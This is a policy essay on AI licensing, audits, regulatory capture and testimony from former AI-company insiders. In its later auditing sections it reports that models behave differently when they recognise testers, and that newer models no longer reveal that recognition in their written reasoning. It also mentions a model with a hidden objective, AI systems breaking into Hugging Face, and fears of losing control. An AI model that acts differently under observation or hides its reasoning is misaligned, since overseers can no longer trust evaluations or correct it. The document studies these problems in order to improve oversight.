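The signatories want the government to expand start-ups' access to computing power and pay for shared datasets and testing tools. They also ask it to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Their economic argument is that a customer who can run a model on its own machines doesn't depend on one supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in a published model that a company might miss or hide if it kept the model closed.

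The letter doesn't mention licences or audits. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads it as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open-weight models, which he thought a reasonable concern after what happened to Fable 5. A company could sign it and still support compulsory checks, as OpenAI does. Many signatories also have money at stake, which explains their enthusiasm but doesn't refute their arguments. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) points out that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the markets for the chips and cloud computing on which large open models run.

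The signatories concede that released parameters are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. They treat this as a risk to manage after publication, with protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". But if a published model turns out to help people build biological weapons, demonstrating the harm won't retrieve the copies. That makes a licence useless after publication, and it is also a reason to review the model beforehand, when the developer can still withhold it. Officials would have to judge the model without its filters and after it had been altered in ways a skilled user could manage.

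Under such a review, defenders such as security firms and researchers could still receive the model some weeks early, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos, and the public could have it later if the tests found no grave danger. Small hospitals and foreign universities would probably get access last, though they are among those who gain most from a free model. Their loss is easier to justify for the few models near the frontier than for the many small ones that developers publish every week.

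An American review would also not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model. Washington could ban such models. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that it was still considering a ban in late August, and that a draft order for a public-private body to supervise releases had stalled. A ban might keep Chinese models out of large American companies, but it would do little about copies on private computers or outside the country. Beijing's proposed licences would apply before a model leaves China. However, the Chinese government plans streamlined procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences, so a developer might be able to export a dangerous model by doing little more than filing a form.

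## Why do many AI ethics researchers distrust these proposals?

Like the trade groups, many AI ethics researchers fear that licences and audits would entrench the largest companies. Most of them still want binding law, often broader than anything the companies have offered, but they object to the companies helping to design it.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) want the Senate to set a timetable for AI legislation and to hear from workers, teachers and civil rights advocates in public. Both work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which rates governments on their AI policies. They write that in 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" that gave technology executives unusual access to senators. The Senate has released no comprehensive record of them. Bills on deceptive election material,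 high-risk AI and personal data later failed, and Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed. That is hard to establish, since Schumer blamed Republicans, who might have withdrawn after public hearings too. But nobody outside the forums can check what executives asked for there, as they can with Sam Altman's public testimony about licences in May 2023.

### Who defines the risk and who supplies the experts

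Companies can shape a rule before anyone drafts it by settling what counts as a risk. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that supposedly objective risks result from human choices about what to name, measure and address. If legislators treat risk as a technical property of a model, they will tend to choose technical remedies and neglect people's rights and means of redress. Suppose a hospital uses Fernhill 4 to decide which patients to see first, and the model underrates the pain of some groups. An auditor who checks only Fernhill's filters against cyberattacks would miss this problem, and Fernhill could pass the audit.

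The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* adds that in 2023 concern about future existential risks often drew attention away from the harms companies were already causing, and from enforcing existing laws against them. This is a persuasive criticism of the proposals' omissions, but it gives little reason to doubt the measures they contain. The break-ins of summer 2026 were real, even if companies may also have commercial reasons to talk about catastrophe.

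Expertise is also concentrated in the companies. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Academics often depend on corporate partnerships for computing power, which affects the questions they ask. Even METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and publishes its findings, receives computing credits from the companies it works with.

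A regulator may therefore have to rely on the industry for staff, tests and much of its evidence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. Even without bribery, officials who learn about the technology mainly from developers may come to share their view of which dangers matter.

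Assessors chosen by the companies face more direct pressure. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, calls this a possible conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an unequal relationship in which evaluators must work without uniform rules. An evaluator who offends Fernhill could lose a client and access to Fernhill 5. As a warning from financial auditing, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

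### An attempt to measure capture

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, tried to catalogue how companies influence AI regulation. Over ten months, seven experts met weekly to discuss news reports, and the team combined their notes with earlier research on the tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical industries. They arrived at 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings
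- conflicting involvement, such as officials moving to companies they used to oversee
- market influence, such as setting standards through industry consortia
- evasion of the law, from ignoring it to moving work to a more lenient country
- influence over knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or exaggerating what a technology can do

The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from their own collection. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team sampled these 75 from 181 suitable articles, which they had narrowed down from 24,629 search results.

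Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They discussed every disagreement and dropped any labels they could not agree on. They ended up with 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the 100 articles. In 49 articles, the researchers also found arguments they considered justifications for capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15).

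The low initial agreement shows how much the labels depend on judgement, although the later discussions probably removed some simple mistakes. The results also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. So the 89 articles are a poor guide to how common capture is, and the researchers say they did not try to measure its extent or its effect on laws.

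The study also defines capture very broadly. It includes breaking copyright law, which companies can do without influencing a regulator, and the argument about innovation, which may sometimes be correct. The study gives good evidence that companies use many channels at once and that officials often repeat the industry's arguments, but a legislator can't use it to tell whether a particular audit bill has been captured. Birhane and colleagues recommend independent audits as one way to resist capture, so their distrust of companies does not extend to auditing itself.

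### The case against licences

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known academic case against licensing in their post *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They published it in June 2023, less than a month after Altman asked senators for licensing.

They doubt that licensing is feasible, because a malicious developer can train a model without a licence. To catch such developers, a government would have to monitor data centres and investigate customers who use a great deal of computing power. But the power needed for any given capability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, then one of the best open language models, was trained on 384 chips in 60 days, which they estimate cost less than $1 million. (The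 rental prices they quote imply a range of about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a cheap supplier.) As costs fall, they argue, officials must monitor more people or give up. They say that licensing only the most powerful models would "at most, buy a few years of time".

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that licences would make some risks worse by leaving fewer companies able to build leading models. If thousands of applications run on one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them. If the model underrates a job applicant, every employer who uses it might reject that person. A few developers would also gain more influence over what people can say to chatbots and which opinions they hear in reply. Licensed companies could dismiss their critics as amateurs who don't know what the technology can do. Kapoor and Narayanan would prefer a diverse group of academics,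 companies and non-profits to build and test advanced models.

Narayanan and Kapoor did support some regulation. Later the same month, they argued that developers of generative AI must publish transparency reports. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they still objected to licences, which they grouped with export controls and bans on open-weight models as attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argued that governments should put more effort into resilience, meaning defences that still work after a dangerous capability has spread.

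The two claims in the 2023 argument, that anyone can evade a licence and that licensing protects incumbents from competition, can both be true if honest start-ups obey the law and criminals do not. The public would then lose competition and gain little safety.

Enforcement against the leading developers now looks easier than Kapoor and Narayanan suggested. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and in June 2026 a single letter led Anthropic to switch off two of its models within hours. Their point about falling costs still holds for the weaker developers who follow. But a delay of a few years before they catch up could be worth having, so the case for licences at the frontier depends partly on whether software companies use that time to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

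### Audits without consequences

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, extended the criticism to audits in a September 2026 paper. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT warned of capture and of "regulatory moats" (rules that keep rivals out). It also noted that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

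Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper and heads CDT's AI Governance Lab, helped show that Facebook's ad delivery could produce biased results, and later led responsible-AI strategy at Facebook's parent company, Meta. She says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. In comments to Mother Jones quoted by Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, she called for measures that change companies' incentives both to test and to fix any problems found.

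In Fernhill's case, an auditor finds that the company relied on an outdated test, but the law requires only that Fernhill receive the report. Fernhill keeps selling the model, and its website says, truthfully, that independent auditors review its safety practices every year. A hospital that would have run its own tests decides not to, so the audit has reduced the amount of checking. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of private regulators for AI, similarly warns that captured regulation may be worse than none if it acts as a smokescreen and discourages officials from acting when they need to.

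Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety techniques such as evaluation frameworks, bias controls and privacy tools, which companies present as answers to public concerns, also help them influence the law. A company can offer its own test as proof that it needs no further supervision. The test may still be good, and legislators should judge it on its merits, but the company will naturally promote tests it expects to pass.

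None of these critics shows that toothless audits are always worse than no audits. If the report is public, customers, journalists and courts can use it even when the regulator does nothing. The smokescreen argument is strongest where the findings stay secret but the company may still advertise that it was audited.

### Oversight by outsiders

Researchers who study auditing have proposed giving more power to people the audited company did not choose. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, compares audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health. It finds that these systems differ greatly in design, and concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable for their algorithms. Legislators also have to decide how outsiders gain access, who supervises them and what happens after they report.

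Two earlier studies show what outsiders can achieve without a contract. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs. The programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. The difference suggests that publicity made the named companies act, although this was not a controlled experiment.

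*Gender Shades* needed only photographs and access to products on sale. Outsiders can't use the same method to find out that Fernhill retrained its model after the safety test, or how the model behaves without its filters. The law would have to give them access to the company's records without the company's invitation, and protect them. At a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024), Raji listed retaliation against auditors, a lack of standards and the weak accountability of audited companies among the main obstacles. She also wanted some uses of AI banned, because an audit cannot make every use acceptable.

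Auditors broadly support compulsory audits. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing or closely related work, surveyed 152 people anonymously and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommend compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and reporting of harm that occurs in practice. They also recommend notifying people when an algorithm helps to decide about them, involving those most likely to be harmed, and evaluating or accrediting auditors. Because auditors stand to gain work from such rules, their support is weak evidence that a mandate would protect the public, and their testimony about the obstacles they meet is more useful.

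### What compulsory audits have achieved

New York City has required audits of hiring algorithms since 2023. An employer who uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check each year whether it treats applicants differently by sex, race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. A bad result does not by itself require the employer to stop using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for compliance with the law. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the duty applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

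The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies it examined, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Applicants can hardly complain about an algorithm they haven't been told about, so a regulator who waits for complaints will miss most violations.

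The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the problem of employers who exempt themselves, because the European Commission publicly designates each online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. These platforms must pay for an annual independent audit of whether they meet their duties under the act, including how they assess and reduce the risks of their services. After a critical report, a platform has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The first reports appeared in late 2024, most of them from large accounting firms.

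Those audits took place, and the public can read them, but it is less clear that they changed what the platforms do. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against Elon Musk's X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before the first audit reports were published. One of the violations was X's failure to give researchers proper access to public data, which supports the argument for oversight by outsiders. The audits may also have led platforms to fix problems quietly, but those fixes are difficult to separate from changes the platforms would have made anyway.

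Frontier developers are more like the large platforms than like New York's employers. They are few, officials know who they are, and a law can set a threshold that leaves them less room to exempt themselves. New York's record is therefore a weak reason to expect OpenAI or Anthropic to escape officials' notice, though it gives much better reason to doubt that an audit duty will work if no official checks the reports.

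### Critics of the industry who support licensing

Some scholars want licences because they worry about discrimination and corporate power. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argue that people harmed by AI have had few opportunities for redress. They would make companies prove, before deployment, that a high-risk system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. A hiring tool could fail these tests, which answers the complaint that licences serve only people who fear catastrophe. But the scheme would cover far more companies than a frontier licence, and so would cost small firms more.

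Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* favours certified independent auditors, licences for all frontier models and serious penalties. An earlier Brookings essay, *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, considers licensing insufficient on its own, especially if it covers only the most capable systems. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, think simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the dangers. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) doubts that a single AI super-regulator would work alongside existing agencies. It prefers reports of harmful incidents and government-overseen third-party audits, which would let officials verify companies' claims without drastically expanding their own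 staff.

Supporters of these measures can fairly ask what critics would accept in the meantime. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new expert agency with powers over safety, competition and data protection. They regard current laws and bills as patches, but concede that any one of them may be better than nothing. If critics reject every bill that companies have influenced, Congress may pass none, and companies will keep deciding for themselves.

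Financial auditing shows that governments can fix a flawed system, though slowly. American securities law began requiring independent audits of listed companies in the 1930s, but Congress did not create an independent board to inspect the auditors until 2002, after Enron collapsed. An imperfect AI audit law is easier to accept if legislators can strengthen it later and other governments remain free to go further, as they do under the Illinois law. The draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers was harder to accept because, Ramzanali and Lenhart report, it would have let companies pay their own evaluators while overriding state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

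## What do people who left AI companies and government say?

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, and former employees have seen some of it. Many of these former employees warn of grave danger. But a legislator can't tell from a warning whether to require a licence, an audit or something else, and former insiders who share the same fears propose different remedies.

### The 2024 letter

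In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that the companies knew far more than the public about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, but had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society. They added that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

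The signatories asked the companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that employees had already earned.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise such concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
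4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The letter argues that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many AI risks break no law. This matters for licensing and auditing, although the letter asks for neither. Suppose an engineer at Fernhill knows that the company retrained its model after the safety test. If no law requires a test of the final version, she has no offence to report and little protection if she speaks. Under an audit law, hiding the retraining from the auditor could be an offence, so she would be safer reporting it. A colleague who only thinks Fernhill's safety plan is too weak would gain no protection, because a weak plan may be legal.

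OpenAI replied that employees already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, and that confidentiality kept its technology from malicious actors, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). That is a good reason to protect technical secrets, but an internal hotline does not resolve the complaint that staff could raise concerns only with the company that might be ignoring them.

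### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, many more current employees signed a letter. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026 after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun human control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow this research deliberately. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a pause. The letter also doesn't mention licences or audits.

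A copy of the signatory list made that evening by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the entries were anonymous. Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who had signed the 2024 letter, also signed this one. Ziegler signed as an Anthropic employee this time.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays an estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff signed the letter. These shares are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Some employees who did not sign may never have seen the letter, and others may have wanted a stronger one.

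Signing also took less courage than in 2024, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter shows that senior people at several competing companies are worried, but it is weak evidence that they disagree with their employers.

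Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the letter too soft. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, while many signatories had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the letter could not have won so many signatures without it. A legislator can infer that the signatories want the option of slowing down, but not that they would vote for any particular bill.

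### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter while working at Anthropic. In early September he resigned and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to build very powerful AI first because they did not trust any rival to do it as carefully. In the passages quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026), he urges other researchers to consider demanding different conditions but does not name a law.

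Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he also had a financial reason not to attack that company. Giving up money is good evidence that he means what he says, but not that he is right.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". An auditor who checked Anthropic against its own rules might therefore have found nothing wrong while Coxon worked there. He did report from direct experience that models often recognise when someone is testing them. His work on training models makes him a better witness on that than on what companies will do in future.

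Colleagues who kept their jobs supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Some of the people closest to the work are clearly very worried, but their percentages are personal judgements. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. That survey predates the current models, so the gap could reflect new evidence, the kind of people who join safety teams, or both.

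Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on resigning from OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that anger over data centres had made the public more receptive, and that repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. As he notes, this happens with true warnings as well as false ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence of whether Coxon is right.

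### Testimony to the New York City Council

On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity would "more likely than not" lose control of AI on its present path, and that this could end in extinction. Two other former employees joined remotely. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, was asked about competition with China and said that American companies were building their own adversary, AI that does not share human goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the 2024 letter, asked for more transparency and slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026).

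The New York City Council was considering ten bills. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) mentions one that would require third-party approval of AI systems in the city and another that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* also mentions a "kill switch". In these accounts, the former employees call for more oversight, but none endorses the approval bill.

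Turner was more specific in a written statement for a Senate hearing that autumn. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Turner asked for whistleblower protection, rapid incident reporting, secure containment of models from training onwards, and real liability. Congress could adopt all of these without requiring licences.

The proposal to give employees a share of fines would compensate some of them for the kind of loss Coxon accepted. But the city can fine a company only for breaking a rule, so an employee who warned of danger rather than wrongdoing, as Coxon did, would receive nothing. A reward would also give informants a financial interest in the case, which the company's lawyers would point out.

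Current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also testified, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send someone only after the council threatened to subpoena them. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to quantify the risk of catastrophe, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that even a 1 per cent chance would be unacceptable. Lawmakers also asked her why OpenAI had just dismissed several safety researchers. She said she wasn't involved in the decision and that company policy protects employees who report safety concerns (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees*).

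### The dismissals at OpenAI

The researchers were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says that an internal investigation found they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and that it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. The three deny wrongdoing. Each gives a different account of what the company told them:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says managers told him, without details and only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
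- Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material, The Insider reports in *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ*.
- Wang says the reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting work, later asked the IT department to end it, then opened a confidential message by accident and told the executive, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.

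Korbak believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for campaigning to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI has not published its evidence or said which policies the three broke. It may have legal reasons to keep those details private, but without them outsiders can't tell which account is right. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024. That explains some of the suspicion, but it doesn't show what happened in 2026.

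In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three researchers asked the company to keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let staff talk freely with outside researchers. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with safety organisations. OpenAI said it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it was sincere, and that clear rules would be an early test of whether it was.

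Whichever side is right, the case matters for compulsory audits because an auditor at Fernhill would learn about the February retraining much sooner from an engineer than from thousands of pages of logs. The engineer will say little if she doesn't know which answers could get her fired. A law that requires audits could solve this by stating what staff may tell an auditor and forbidding retaliation against them for doing so.

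### Two arguments for private auditors

Miles Brundage moved from OpenAI to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits to be mandatory for all frontier developers. He and his colleagues have drawn up a design for these audits. The proposal gives legislators a specific requirement to accept or reject, which a general call for oversight does not.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, also wants independent auditors, but because of a different worry. In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional after the restrictions of June 2026, he called the danger of catastrophe real and regretted that he could not do more inside the government to counter officials who played it down. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. He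 doubted that officials could write a good standard soon, because few of them had any experience with frontier AI.

He made three further objections. Companies recover much of a model's cost in the first months after release, so each week of delay is expensive. Developers learn to improve safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model. And if only a few organisations have access, people who are already powerful will gain the most. The second objection supports gradually releasing models that might cause ordinary harm, but it is a poor argument for releasing a model whose first serious failure could kill thousands.

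Ball also predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a standard, but they cleared GPT-5.6 before finishing their framework.

His alternative is to regulate companies instead of individual models, as he and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises the plan. A federal law would require developers to publish safety frameworks. Private auditors would check each company against its own framework and examine how the company controls the use of AI to build better AI. The government would certify the auditors, much as states license accountants, but would not review models itself.

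This would prevent officials from blocking a particular model because they disliked its developer. They would still have some influence, since an auditor that feared losing its certificate might try to please them. A company with a vague framework could also pass an audit easily.

Ball joined OpenAI as its head of strategic futures on 6 July, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). He already had the job lined up when he wrote the essay, which notes that it does not represent OpenAI's views. The Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a critical profile, points out that his employer spends millions of dollars on lobbying about AI. His plan resembles the annual audits in OpenAI's June blueprint, but he had argued for regulating companies a year earlier, so that idea can't have come from the job. It may be one reason OpenAI wanted him. His views have also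 caused the company trouble. Two weeks after he started, a senior Pentagon official publicly attacked them, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

### How much weight the testimony can bear

Former insiders are most useful when they describe what they saw, such as how a company handled a warning or whether staff could speak to an outside tester. Their experience helps less when they forecast extinction, and less still when they judge whether a federal agency would run a licensing system well. Ball can speak to that last question because he has worked in government, but most of the researchers can't.

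People who speak out are also unrepresentative, because an engineer who thinks her company is careful has little reason to resign in public. Resignation letters therefore overstate how alarmed the average employee is. The silence of current employees is hard to interpret too. Mowshowitz writes that companies discourage them from discussing extinction, mostly through workplace culture, so interviews on the subject feature mainly people who have left. Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute work under strict non-disclosure agreements, though Mint's *AI oversight* reports that they privately share many of Coxon's concerns. Confidentiality can hide both reassuring and frightening test results, which readers usually can't check.

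Mowshowitz takes the resignations as evidence that talk of catastrophe is not a marketing trick, because a company that wanted such publicity would not make its most worried employees leave before they could speak out. This argument is persuasive in Coxon's case but less so for the July letter, which two companies endorsed and one helped write.

People who left AI companies and government can have a stake in this debate through their new jobs. Brundage's institute promotes auditing, and Ball works for a company that an audit law would cover. Leike and Ziegler moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, its main competitor. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but a legislator should give more weight to arguments that go against their employers' interests.

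They disagree mainly about whom to trust. The 2024 signatories thought companies could not hold themselves to account and wanted employees to be able to go to regulators and the public. Ball is more afraid of officials with wide discretion, and would let them certify auditors but not judge models. They also disagree about speed. Kokotajlo wants development to slow down. When Ball signed the July letter, he wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. But Ball's case for wide access concerns finished models, so a government could slow the training of new models, as Kokotajlo wants, and still let the public use existing ones.

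## Can an auditor tell whether an advanced model is safe?

Miles Brundage and Dean Ball both assume that a skilled outsider with enough access can learn things about an AI company that the public can rely on. Recent experiments and one real investigation partly test that assumption. They suggest that auditors can answer many narrow questions about a model and its developer, but can't show that a frontier model is safe.

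### Why passing a test doesn't prove safety

Suppose Fernhill improves the filters on Fernhill 4, and an auditor then sends the model 3,000 dangerous requests. The filters block every one. If they failed on average once in 1,000 requests, the chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be roughly 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But if people send 100,000 such requests a day, a rate below that limit could still mean up to 100 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million requests without a failure.

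Even that calculation holds only if the auditor's requests resemble real ones. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, and many will keep rewording a request until the model complies. Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar weakness. Testers who get a model to write a working cyberattack have shown that it can, but if they fail, a more skilled team might still succeed.

Models may also behave differently under test. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying what it told them about the user. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects were small on average, but that users described as AI company employees tended to get more cautious answers. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they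 had recognised the user, but that newer ones no longer do.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't "think that you're looking". Steinhardt objects that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor could both test a model and sample its ordinary use, since the samples would at least help to show whether the test results were typical.

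### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An auditor with black-box access sends requests to a model and reads the answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gave each word or some of the numbers passed between its layers (the successive stages of its calculation). An auditor with white-box access can examine all of these and the model's parameters, and can often alter the model to see what changes.

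An auditor with deeper access to a model can find things that the model's answers don't show. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on a model with a hidden objective. A team with access to the model's parameters and training data discovered the objective, while a team with only black-box access did not.

Companies resist deep access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. They have some reason to worry, since researchers have extracted training data from models through ordinary black-box access. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replies that outsiders already inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

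Auditing a company takes more than access to its model. Chiodo says auditors "need access to people, primarily," and thinks an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none.

### What each level of audit could establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how to audit companies that develop closed models, whose parameters stay private. Ball is one of the 48 authors, although the paper notes that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. Several others work for organisations that evaluate models, so they have a professional interest in the field's growth.

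Under this design, auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims. They would also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the applicable regulations and the best practice in the industry. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or weapons development
- unintended behaviour, including loss of control over a model
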